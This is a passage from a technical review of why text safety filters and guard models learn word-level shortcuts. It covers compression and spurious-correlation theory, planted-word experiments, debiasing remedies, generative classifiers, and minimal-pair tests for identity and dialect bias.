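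The network chose the correct label out of four in only 49% of cases, but it distinguished animals from vehicles in 97%. Retraining its last layer on data without the misleading pairing raised four-label accuracy to 68%, compared with 88% for a network trained on photographs alone. The earlier layers therefore still contained some of the information needed to choose the right label, though apparently not all of it. The results probably differ from those of the earlier experiments because the digit determined only half of the answer, so the network couldn't reach a low training loss without using the photograph.

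### The compression account

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict when a network will move from a simple feature to a complex one. Imagine that two people have the same collection of texts, but only one of them has the labels and she wants to send them to the other. She can send a rule that predicts most of the labels, followed by whatever is needed to correct its mistakes. The length of her message in bits is

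L(rule) + Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where L(rule) is the length of the rule's description and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label of text i. A correct label with a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.1 costs 3.3 bits. She pays for the rule once, but the cost of the labels grows with the number of texts. The hypothesis is that training a network gives roughly the rule with the shortest total message.

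This example uses invented numbers to compare three rules. The wording rule classifies a text only by whether it contains alarming words. The intent rule classifies it by what the writer wants. The third rule uses intent too, but also detects which team of annotators labelled the text and reproduces that team's labelling habits.

| Rule | Bits to describe it | Labels predicted correctly | Bits per text | Total for 1,000 texts | Total for 10,000 texts | Total for 200,000 texts |
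|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 50 | 90% | 0.469 | **519** | 4,740 | 93,849 |
| Intent | 1,000 | 98% | 0.141 | 1,141 | **2,414** | 29,288 |
| Intent and annotators' habits | 10,000 | 99.5% | 0.045 | 10,045 | 10,454 | **19,083** |

The intent rule takes 950 more bits to encode than the wording rule but saves about 0.33 bits per text, so its total is lower once there are more than around 2,900 texts. Above around 94,000 texts, the third rule has the lowest total. The third rule is the most accurate on this data, but part of it is useless on texts labelled by anyone else, so adding data helps the filter at first and later makes it worse on new sources.

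The timing of the switch depends more on the number of texts whose wording does not match the label than on the total number of texts. If wording matched the label in 80% of texts instead of 90%, the first switch would come at about 1,600 texts. If it matched in every text, the switch would never come, because the intent rule would not shorten the description. This agrees with the first experiment of Shah and colleagues, where every feature predicted the label perfectly and additional features could only lengthen the description. In their noisy version, a complex feature would save just 0.1 bits per example, so by this account a switch should occur, but possibly only with a much larger training set.

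Marty and colleagues tested the account on small networks that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's colour matched the label in 75% of images, and its shape always did. Networks relied on colour when they had little training data and on shape when they had more. In another experiment, the shape matched the label in only 85% of images, and a watermark showed which colour went with which label in that image. To use the watermark, a network had to memorise 100 patterns. Networks relied on shape when the training set was medium-sized and on the watermark when it was large.

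Across many such settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is high, but the prediction already uses a good deal of information about the networks. To estimate how long a rule's description is, Marty and colleagues trained the same kind of network on data where only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss before it had learned the feature. A "simple" rule is therefore one that this kind of network learns quickly, and the experiment tests whether learning speeds measured separately predict which feature a network learns when several are predictive. The real networks also changed over gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

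This study used no text, and its networks started from random weights, whereas safety filters usually start from a language model. Marty and colleagues argue that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn, because the network already contains much of what it needs to express them. If so, a guard model should need far fewer examples than an untrained network to learn about intent. Pretraining evidently doesn't remove the problem, since guard models such as Qwen3Guard still react to trigger words.

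### Where single-word correlations come from

So far the correlation between wording and label has been a given. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, analyse how such correlations get into a dataset. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label. With two labels and words as features, this means

p(y = 1 | text contains word i) = 0.5 for every word i

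Their reason is that the meaning of a text depends on how its words combine. "Amazing" can follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader doesn't judge a film review by that word alone.

Now suppose someone collects texts for such a task and has a slight bias. Whenever she comes across a harmless text that contains the word "poison", she discards it with probability r and draws another. All the harmful texts with "poison" stay in, along with a share 1 − r of the harmless ones, so the share of harmful texts among those containing the word becomes

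p = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 52.6% when r = 0.1 and 90.9% when r = 0.9. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the results look similar, not that people work this way.

To detect the bias, they count the n texts that contain the word, take the observed share p̂ with a given label, and calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where p₀ is the share expected without bias, here 0.5. For r = 0.1, z is on average about 0.053·√n, which is 0.5 for 100 texts and 5.3 for 10,000. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It has a vocabulary of 28,000 words, and their correction for testing so many words at once requires a z of about 5. A word with r = 0.1 would typically pass that mark after about 9,000 appearances.

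More data from the same source leaves the correlation at 52.6%, but it increases the number of weak correlations that can be distinguished from chance, and so the number that are useful for a network to learn. In the compression account, knowing about this bias saves 0.002 bits per text that contains the word. If storing the word's effect took 10 bits, the savings would equal that after about 5,000 such texts.

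Very many words in SNLI failed the test, including ordinary ones like "for", "to" and "near". Far fewer failed in a random sample of about a quarter of the data. Gardner and colleagues also gave trained networks single words as inputs. For a network trained on SNLI, the 50 words most strongly tied to a label raised the predicted probability of that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 words least tied to it. The difference was 2.2 points for a network trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size. This fits the theory, although the two networks differed in type and a single word is a very unnatural input.

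### When a single word is legitimate evidence

Gardner and colleagues call all correlations between single words and labels spurious. This seems too strong for a safety filter, because the word "poison" is surely informative. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, raises this objection with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". In reviews written by people who love pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. The label is invariant to the topic, meaning that changing the topic alone doesn't change it.

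A group of reviewers who dislike pizza is enough to break the correlation between "pizza" and positive reviews, but the correlation for "amazing" lasts as long as the word keeps its meaning. In "How can I poison my neighbour's dog without anyone noticing?", "neighbour" is like "pizza" and "poison" is like "amazing". Words that name a person's identity should also behave like "pizza" if a filter has learned to associate them with abuse.

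Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that a word can affect the label without predicting it on its own. For example, suppose a dataset contains four equally common requests, which ask how to make a dog ill, make it well, stop it getting ill, and stop it getting well. The first and last are harmful. "Make", "stop", "ill" and "well" each appear equally often in harmful and harmless requests, so none of them predicts the label on its own. Yet swapping "make" with "stop", or "ill" with "well", reverses the label. Unless the frequencies balance exactly, at least one of the words does predict the label, even if nobody was biased. Real language has far more combinations, so a dataset where no word is informative is close to impossible.

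Gardner and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They accept that using the word "amazing" helps if the goal is to classify reviews accurately, but object to it when the goal is a machine that understands how people express opinions. A filter's operator mostly wants accurate classification, at least for ordinary traffic. But people trying to get past the filter choose their own words, so they partly control the correlation between wording and intent. A filter that has to cope with them needs something closer to understanding.

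Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to keep both points. They describe a word by two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that a text with the word and a given label would lose that label if another fitting word took its place.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a text without the word, and with a different label, would gain the label if someone put the word in.

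The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both averages over the contexts in which a word could occur. Both are low for "neighbour" as a sign of harm, so a filter should ignore it. "Poison" often has a high probability of necessity, since replacing it with "walk" makes the request about the dog harmless. But its probability of sufficiency is low, as the question about garden plants shows. A filter should therefore take "poison" into account but never decide on that word alone. Joshi and colleagues think that most features language researchers call spurious, including the word "not", are of the same kind as "poison".

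This makes it harder to say how badly a classifier depends on a shortcut. If replacing "poison" changes the verdict, that doesn't show the classifier is using a shortcut, because the verdict ought to change. The tester has to keep the word and change the rest of the text, which can make the text harder to classify for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues tested one network on two sets of sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair shared most of their words, but one did not follow from the other. The network was right on 93.6% of the pairs from an ordinary dataset and 56.2% of those from a purpose-built test. The second set also required an understanding of grammar that the training data rarely called for, so part of the low score may have nothing to do with shared words.

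Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone can't identify the harmful correlations, and that someone has to know which changes to a text should affect its label. Two datasets with identical word counts could therefore require different filters. A detailed moderation policy supplies some of that knowledge, though such a policy is easier to write for poisoning than for a category such as harassment.

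### Where the training data leave the boundary open

Even knowing exactly which words matter wouldn't determine where the boundary lies if the data contained no examples near it. Filters A and B, introduced at the start, agreed on the scores for ordinary texts about dogs but gave opposite verdicts on the unusual ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different classifiers that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

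Underspecification differs from cases where a shortcut improves accuracy on held-out data, for instance because the annotators themselves reacted to alarming words. In those cases, every well-trained classifier should have much the same defect. With underspecification, a better classifier with the same held-out accuracy exists, and the training procedure may or may not return it.

Gardner and colleagues give a reason to expect large gaps in the data. Suppose a text has 50 yes-or-no features and a developer collects a million examples at random from all possible combinations. The chance that any two of them differ in exactly one feature is about 2%, so the developer would learn almost nothing about the effect of changing one feature alone. Real texts are much more alike than random combinations, so the gaps are smaller, but a harmful text and a nearly identical harmless one seldom appear together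 unless someone writes them on purpose. Where there are no examples, nothing in the data counteracts simplicity bias, and a network may learn a rule that changes its classification less often than it should.

D'Amour and colleagues measured how much the outcome can vary. They took five copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random numbers used in pretraining, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MultiNLI. All 100 classifiers had an accuracy between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test, but their results varied much more on most of the tests designed to expose shortcuts. One of these, HANS, consists of sentence pairs that share their words whether or not one sentence follows from the other. The rank correlation between accuracy on HANS and accuracy on the standard test was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. A developer who picked the classifier with the highest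 accuracy on the standard test would have been little more likely to get the best one on HANS than a developer who picked at random.

It is unclear how this fits with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks consistently learned the same feature. A plausible explanation is that their features differed sharply in simplicity, while real text contains many cues that are about equally hard to learn, so small chance differences in training determine which ones a network learns.

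The two accounts also have different implications for whether filters share their errors. Shah and colleagues found that the same small changes to the simplest feature fooled several types of network, because all of them relied on it. By contrast, D'Amour and colleagues analysed networks with random first layers and found that a small shift aimed at one network could triple its error while hardly affecting another with the same accuracy. A second filter trained on similar data will therefore add little protection if the first one's mistakes come mostly from obvious shortcuts. If they come mostly from random variation in training, even a copy trained with a different random seed could catch some of what the first one misses.

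## Training experiments: planted correlations and ways to remove them

Nobody knows all the shortcuts in a real moderation dataset, so it is hard to tell how many of a filter's errors each one causes. Researchers can measure the effect of a shortcut more clearly by planting it themselves. They alter the training data so that a harmless word predicts the label, train a classifier, and test it on texts in which the word does not predict the label.

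### Planting a word

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, planted correlations between three words and the labels by removing training examples. They took 50,000 Amazon reviews labelled positive or negative and removed every negative review containing "book" and every positive one containing "movie". They also took 50,000 comments from the Jigsaw dataset, half of them toxic, and removed every harmless comment containing "people". They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained encoder similar to BERT, on the remaining examples.

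On test reviews with the same planted correlation, the classifier was right 95.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 53.3% on ordinary reviews containing "book" or "movie" and 50.3% on ordinary comments containing "people", both close to chance. Classifiers trained on the same amount of unaltered data scored 95.6% and 82.2%. The ordinary reviews contained as much praise and complaint as any others, so the classifier must have made almost no use of them when a planted word was present. The filtering had left no counterexamples in the training data, and a single word is about the simplest feature a network can learn.

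To see how fine-tuning had changed the network, Chew and colleagues gave it one word at a time, averaged the outputs of its last layer into a vector, and then looked for the words with the most similar vectors. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "baffled", "flawed" and "disappointing". The neighbours of "people" changed from words like "women", "person" and "citizens" to ones like "idiots", "stupidity" and "coward".

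They turned this into a score by passing a word's 100 nearest neighbours from before and after fine-tuning through a reference classifier f*, trained on unaltered data:

spurious score = (1/100) Σ |f*(neighbour i before) − f*(neighbour i after)|

On a scale from 0 to 100, "movie" scored 67.4 after training on the altered reviews and 0.09 after training on unaltered ones. "Film" scored 0.03 both times, even though it had been one of the closest neighbours of "movie", so the classifier had learned something about the word "movie" rather than about films.

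Chew and colleagues think this movement explains how the planted word comes to dominate the verdict. But the classifier computes its score from the output of the last layer, so a network that has learned to associate "movie" with a low score has to place it in a low-scoring region, where "disappointing" already is. The new neighbours may therefore just describe the shortcut in another way rather than explain it.

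Their remedy is to keep the network close to its pretrained state, because pretraining involved no sentiment or toxicity labels. They tried four versions. One freezes the network and trains only the final classification layer. Another penalises changes to each word's vector. A third adds the penalty λ Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)² to the loss, where θᵢ⁰ is the pretrained value of parameter i. The fourth, prompt tuning, freezes the network and trains extra vectors that it receives along with the text. For comparison, they retrained only the final layer of the faulty classifier on unaltered data.

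| Training method | Amazon, planted correlation | Amazon, ordinary texts with a planted word | Jigsaw, planted correlation | Jigsaw, ordinary texts with the planted word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| Frozen network | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Penalty on changed word vectors | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Penalty on changed parameters | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
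| Prompt tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Final layer retrained on 5% of the unaltered data | 93.6% | 83.1% | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| Final layer retrained on all the unaltered data | 93.4% | 88.9% | 85.9% | 78.0% |
| Whole network trained on unaltered data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

The penalty on changed parameters removed most of the damage with little loss of accuracy. It doesn't require anyone to know what the shortcut is, but someone has to choose λ. Chew and colleagues searched values from 1 to 20,000 and found that those giving higher accuracy on ordinary texts generally gave lower accuracy on texts with the planted correlation. A developer who had only the altered data would see that a strong penalty lowered accuracy there, but couldn't see the improvement on ordinary texts.

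Retraining the final layer on a small amount of unaltered data raised accuracy on the Amazon reviews by 30 points, so the earlier layers must still have contained much of the information about what reviewers thought. Du's network, which confused dogs with cats, recovered in a similar way, and both recoveries were only partial.

Staying close to the pretrained network works for "movie" because nothing in pretraining links the word to bad reviews. It might not work for words that people already use in hostile ways online. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct associations from pretraining.

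### Telling accidental words from meaningful ones

Outside such an experiment, someone first has to work out which words are shortcuts. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, call a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. To estimate this, they take a sentence containing the word, remove the word, and search the dataset for the most similar context with a different word in the gap. They then compare the labels of the two sentences. With labels of +1 and −1, the estimated effect of a word w that occurs in N sentences is

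τ = (1/N) Σ (label of the sentence − label of its match)

For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive review, and its match, which has "rare" instead of "refreshing", comes from a negative one. This pair adds 2 to the sum for "refreshing". A positive phrase about Spielberg's direction matches a positive phrase about the direction of someone called Kevin, so that pair adds nothing to the sum for "Spielberg". The method approximates the replacement test in Joshi and colleagues' probability of necessity without anyone having to write or label new sentences.

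The estimate depends on close matches, which some sentences lack. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier to sort words into spurious and genuine. Its inputs include τ and the similarity of the matches, and they trained it on 113 to 264 hand-labelled words per dataset. Across two sentiment datasets and two toxicity datasets, its AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.82. An AUC of 0.66 means that it ranks a spurious word and a genuine one in the wrong order about a third of the time. A classifier trained on words from one dataset worked about as well on another dataset for the same task, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.74.

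Deleting the words rated most likely to be spurious raised performance by up to 20 or 30 points on texts where such words pointed to the wrong label. Performance fell by about 20 points on sentiment texts where the words pointed to the right label. There were more texts of this second kind, so overall performance fell, and a developer who looked only at the average would have kept the shortcuts.

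Deleting words is also a crude fix for a safety filter, because it can remove real evidence such as "poison". The word classifier wrongly listed "parasites", for example, as a spurious sign of toxicity. Wang and Culotta found that many errors involved words too rare to have good matches.

### Remedies that change the data or the loss

Other remedies keep all the words and change which examples the classifier sees or how much each one counts. For text, researchers usually test these remedies on CivilComments, a dataset in which some comments mention one of eight identities, such as a religion or a race, and those mentions correlate with toxicity. Pairing each identity with each label, toxic or non-toxic, gives 16 groups, and researchers report the lowest accuracy among them. A worst-group accuracy of 60% could mean that the classifier flags 40% of the harmless comments that mention some identity,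 or that it misses 40% of the toxic ones.

The most direct remedy is counterfactual data. Wang and Culotta mention work by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, who had people edit texts just enough to reverse the label and found large drops in classifiers' accuracy. Developers can put both versions in the training set. For a linear classifier, a harmful text x⁺ and its harmless counterpart x⁻ impose the conditions w·x⁺ ≥ 1 and −w·x⁻ ≥ 1, which add up to

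w·(x⁺ − x⁻) ≥ 2

Every feature shared by both texts in a pair cancels out. In the earlier example, a single counterexample that mentioned a town left intent with a weight of only 0.36, because the classifier memorised the town. If the counterexample is paired with a harmless text that has the same wording and mentions the same town, the solution is a weight of 1 on intent and 0 on everything else. In this model, one pair therefore raises the weight on intent more than ten separate counterexamples do. The writers don't need a list of shortcuts, but they need to know which edits should change the label, and writing the texts takes a lot of work.

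Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead makes training concentrate on whichever group is doing worst. It looks for the weights that minimise

max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

To use this method, developers need to know the group of every training example, so someone must have identified the shortcut and labelled the data for it. The method also can't help a group with no examples. The altered Amazon data, for instance, had no negative reviews containing "book" to give more weight to. If a network can fit every training example, the loss of every group can approach zero while the shortcut remains. Sagawa and colleagues, who proposed the method for neural networks, therefore stress that it needs strong regularisation, meaning limits on how closely the network fits the training data.

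Just Train Twice doesn't require developers to label which training examples contain a shortcut. They train an ordinary classifier for a few epochs and pick out the examples it misclassifies. If the classifier relies on a shortcut, these should mostly be examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label. Developers then train a second classifier with more weight on those examples. Correct-n-Contrast also uses a first classifier's predictions, but trains the second to give similar internal vectors to examples that have the same label and apparently different shortcuts.

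The margin-control losses of Puli and colleagues need only one round of training. Each has its minimum at some moderate margin m, which encourages uniform margins. There are four versions:

- Spectral decoupling is the λ·score² penalty from the section on linear classifiers. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2.
- The log penalty adds λ·ln(1 + m²), which grows more slowly for large margins.
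- σ-stitch uses ordinary cross-entropy up to a margin of u and its mirror image beyond that. If u is 2, a margin of 3 has the same loss as a margin of 1.
- σ-damp replaces m in the cross-entropy with m·(1 − σ(m/T)), which peaks when m is about 1.28T and then falls.

Puli and colleagues compared these methods on CivilComments. They first chose the settings, such as learning rates and penalties, using validation data with group labels, then repeated the comparison without group labels.

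| Method | Worst-group accuracy, settings chosen with group labels | Worst-group accuracy, settings chosen without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 69.9% | 53.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 69.9% | 67.8% |
| Log penalty | 68.4% | 66.8% |
| σ-damp | 69.6% | 65.6% |
| σ-stitch | 67.8% | 66.0% |

With group labels, every remedy gained 8 to 10 points, and the differences among them are too small to mean much with two training runs each. Without group labels, Just Train Twice did worse than no remedy, probably because the first classifier's mistakes also include mislabelled and ambiguous comments. Developers can't tell from average accuracy when the second classifier is learning those. The margin-control losses kept most of their gains without group labels. They were also faster to train, at about 60 minutes per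 epoch compared with 120 for Just Train Twice and 360 for Correct-n-Contrast.

Even the best result leaves a 30% error rate in the worst group. Some of that error probably comes from ambiguous labels, which no change to the loss would fix.

Retraining the final layer works best with data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label, and someone must again know the shortcut to collect such data. In Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, a version that only balances toxic and harmless comments reached a worst-group accuracy of 58.1%, compared with 53.3% for ordinary training. Just Train Twice reached 55.6% without group labels, so that method doesn't always do harm. Li and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch, and their scores for ordinary training are well below those of Puli and colleagues, so it makes sense to compare methods only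 within each study.

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, try to remove simple features without identifying them. They attach a small extra network partway up the main one and train it to predict the label from the features available there. Periodically, they adjust the layers below until the extra network predicts no better than chance, which erases the features it was using. The higher layers then have to rely on more complex features. This improved results on several image datasets, but they did not test it on text. In a safety filter, it could easily erase "poison" along with the real shortcuts, because both are easy to detect in the early layers.

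### A classification layer, a generated label or written reasoning

Guard models also differ in whether they write out reasoning when they produce a verdict, and this could affect what they learn. Written reasoning made no difference in the comparison by Na described earlier, but it lowered F1 from 80.02 to 72.97 in T5, an older and smaller model.

Na also tested whether the reasoning influences the verdict. Generating the reasoning several times and taking a majority vote changed the verdict on only 5% of inputs. A linear probe on the model's activations predicted a harmful verdict with about the same confidence, 0.67, near the start of the reasoning as at the end. The model seems to usually settle on a verdict early and then justify it. If so, reasoning wouldn't correct an early verdict based on a shortcut. This may be because the written reasoning in the training data always supports a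 verdict that was already known. A model trained on examples in which the reasoning overturns an initial verdict might behave differently.

LeanGuard, Na's encoder with a classification layer, had the highest F1 of the three designs. But it uses a different and more recently pretrained network, so the result doesn't show that a classification layer is better than a generated label. Na claims only that a classification layer is good enough.

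The designs differed much more at a strict threshold. With the false positive rate fixed at 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful texts and the reasoning model caught 10.1%. The reasoning model's scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, so they barely rank the texts it is confident about, and no threshold can separate its correct blocks from its confident mistakes.

LeanGuard also tolerated wrong labels well. After Na flipped 30% of the training labels at random, its F1 fell only from 83.04 to 80.56. Random errors are easier to tolerate, however, because they are unrelated to the text and mostly cancel out, whereas errors by annotators who react to alarming words would not.

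None of these results show which design relies least on shortcuts. To find out, researchers would have to plant the same correlation in the training data of all three and test them on texts where it doesn't hold.

### Asking how well each label explains the text

The classifiers described so far estimate p(y | x), the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier estimates p(x | y), the probability of the text given each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

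p(harmful | x) = p(x | harmful)·p(harmful) / [p(x | harmful)·p(harmful) + p(x | harmless)·p(harmless)]

In their version for text, Li and colleagues put a special token for the label before each text and train a language model to predict each word from the label and the preceding words. To classify a new text, they run the model once with each label and choose the label that makes the text more probable.

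One argument is that an ordinary classifier learns little more once a shortcut has made the loss on most examples tiny, while a generative classifier keeps learning about the other words in every text because it still has to predict them.

The shortcut still affects the verdict. Each word or phrase adds to the score the natural logarithm of its probability in harmful texts divided by its probability in harmless ones. If "poisonous" is ten times more common in harmful texts and "garden plants" is twenty times more common in harmless ones, the first adds 2.3 to the score of the dog owner's question and the second subtracts 3.0. The filter would then allow the question if the other words were neutral.

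The Gaussian classifier in the earlier section on theory is a simple generative classifier, and it shows another possible advantage. When features are independent within each class, a feature's weight is the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. In the worked example, wording is +3 or −3 and intent is +1 or −1. Suppose wording matches the label in 90% of texts, while intent always matches but has added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Wording then contributes 4.4 to the score and intent contributes 8. A harmful request in harmless wording scores 8 − 4.4 = +3.6, so the filter blocks it. Making the wording feature ten times larger doesn't change its contribution, because its weight becomes ten times smaller, whereas in max-margin training the shortcut had the advantage because it was larger.

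The advantage depends on how reliably the classifier detects intent. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the contribution of intent falls to 2 and the filter lets the same request through. Li and colleagues likewise find that generative classifiers rely more on features that vary little within a class.

On CivilComments, their generative classifier had the highest worst-group accuracy in the comparison, 61.4%, but its average accuracy was only 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ordinary training. If about a tenth of the comments are toxic, a 20% error rate means that it flagged at least 11% of the harmless ones, even if it missed every toxic comment. A filter with that false positive rate would be unusable, though moving the threshold might help. The results for images were much better, with higher average accuracy on three of four datasets and better performance under distribution shift.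 Older work also gives some reason for caution, since Ng and Jordan found in 2001 that naive Bayes, a simple generative classifier, learns from fewer examples than its discriminative counterpart but tends to have a higher error rate when data is plentiful.

*Safety Reconstructed* applies the idea to a guard model, LLaDA-Guard. It starts from a masked-diffusion model, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. The procedure hides 15% of the words and measures how well the model can restore them, once with the label "unsafe" visible and once with "safe". It repeats this with three random selections of words, and the score is an estimate of

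log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

When LLaDA-Guard classifies a reply, it hides only words in the reply and leaves the prompt visible, so an alarming prompt should affect the result less. The paper tests this by attaching the same 250 safe replies to both safe and unsafe prompts. The unsafe prompts raised the share of replies classified as unsafe by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. The increase was less than half a point for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which predict labels in the usual way but have separate instructions for judging replies. Developers can evidently prevent the prompt from skewing the result without using a generative classifier.

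LLaDA-Guard allowed 87.9% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, compared with 80.2% for the largest Qwen3Guard and 77.0% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 allowed 94.8%, but its average F1 on the paper's other tests was about 7 points lower than LLaDA-Guard's.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from modelling p(x | y), because the guard models also differ in their base models and training data. In the paper's comparison, LLaDA-Guard's average F1 across five tests drops from 83.3 to 79.2 when it predicts the label directly. But both results use the same weights, which were trained to restore words, so a drop is unsurprising. A fair comparison would train the same base model twice on the same 40,000 examples, once for each method, as Na did for reasoning.

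LLaDA-Guard isn't purely generative either. Its loss has two parts:

L = cross-entropy of the score + λ·(loss for restoring the words under the correct label)

A model can reduce the cross-entropy through another form of the same shortcut, making a few telltale words much more probable under one label. Only the restoring part requires the model to account for the rest of the text, so Li and colleagues' argument only partly applies to LLaDA-Guard.

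### From planted words to natural ones

Planting a word makes cause and effect easy to establish. Chew and colleagues knew that "movie" was irrelevant, and they could use classifiers trained on unaltered data to see what accuracy was possible. The planted correlation was perfect, which is rare for natural correlations. When they weakened it to 90% and 80%, the neighbours of "movie" and "book" still moved in the same directions, but less.

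Some natural correlations have a similar effect. In the unaltered Jigsaw data, 94% of comments containing "Canada" were labelled toxic. Before fine-tuning, the word's neighbours were other places, such as Spain and Australia, and afterwards they included "hypocrisy" and "ridiculous".

With natural correlations, however, researchers have no known answers to check their results against. When Chew and colleagues used their score to search for natural shortcuts, they had no unaltered data for the reference classifier, so they used one trained on the suspect data. Human annotators agreed that 40% to 53% of the 50 highest-scoring words in each dataset were spurious. One word they judged spurious for film reviews was "not", which Joshi and colleagues put in the same class as "poison".

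Natural shortcuts also tend to occur together. A dataset's harmful texts may differ from its harmless ones in topic, length, formatting and source, so a classifier that stops using one cue can switch to another. This may partly explain why remedies of this kind have failed on unseen datasets of prompt attacks.

The biggest difference between planted-word experiments and real safety filters is that a planted word carries no real information about harm, so the best classifier ignores it. Many alarming words are real evidence of harm, but filters tend to overweight them. A more realistic experiment would strengthen the correlation between "poison" and the harmful label, then measure whether a remedy returns the word's weight to its original level or removes it altogether.

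## Behavioural tests: pairs of texts that differ in one respect

Researchers have to train the classifier themselves to plant a word in it. Most people who want to examine a filter can only submit texts and read the scores or verdicts, but that is enough for a behavioural test. The tester submits two texts that differ in one respect, usually written for the purpose, and checks whether the results differ when they should.

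### Two kinds of pair

A label-preserving pair changes something that should make no difference:

- My Catholic neighbour walks his dog at six.
- My Muslim neighbour walks his dog at six.

Both sentences are harmless. If the second scores much higher, the filter is reacting to the religion, since nothing else has changed.

A label-changing pair makes the smallest edit that turns a harmless text into a harmful one:

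- How do I stop my neighbour's dog eating rat poison?
- How do I get my neighbour's dog to eat rat poison?

A filter that relies on the word "poison" gives both questions a high score and blocks the first by mistake.

Both are minimal pairs. A contrast set is a larger collection of small edits to one text. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines it as any sample from

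{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where x is the original text, d measures how much two texts differ, ε is a small number, and y′ is the correct label of x′. A classifier is consistent on the set if it labels every member correctly.

Consistency is a strict measure because it counts a pair only when the filter classifies both texts correctly. Suppose every text in a set of label-changing pairs contains an alarming word. A filter that blocks all texts with alarming words classifies half the texts correctly but never both texts in a pair. Tossing a coin also classifies half the texts correctly on average, but it gets both texts right in about a quarter of the pairs.

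However, the first filter's fault would already be visible in its FPR and FNR on the same texts, which would be 100% and 0%. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models on published pairs. The share of pairs that a model got completely right was always within 0.8 percentage points of the product of its accuracies on the original and edited texts, so counting complete pairs added almost no information to those accuracies. Checking whether errors coincided in label-preserving pairs was more informative. Hy4 Preview's errors on hateful statements and their misspelled versions had a correlation of 0.55, which suggests a systematic fault rather than bad luck with particular texts.

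### Identity words and dialect

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) investigated why "I am a gay man" had scored as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests. The training data consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in a held-out sample, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

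To measure the effect, they inserted identity words into templates such as "I hate all ___" and "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then calculated the FPR for each word t and added up the differences from the overall rate:

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

This sum is zero if the filter treats every identity word alike. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, which reduced the sum by 29%. Almost all the passages were harmless, and they contained the words that had appeared too often in toxic comments. The same sum for FNRs fell by 16%, and AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed. Adding 4,620 random passages didn't help, so the improvement didn't come simply from having more data.

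A filter can also be biased against a dialect. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African American English (AAE) understand the second sentence as harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) gives this example. In that paper, Sap, Card and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used Twitter datasets and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier marked 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The equivalent rates for "abusive" in the second dataset were 26.0% and 4.5%. The first classifier's overall accuracy was higher for AAE (94.3% against 87.5%), so accuracy alone would suggest that it favoured AAE. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive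 Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

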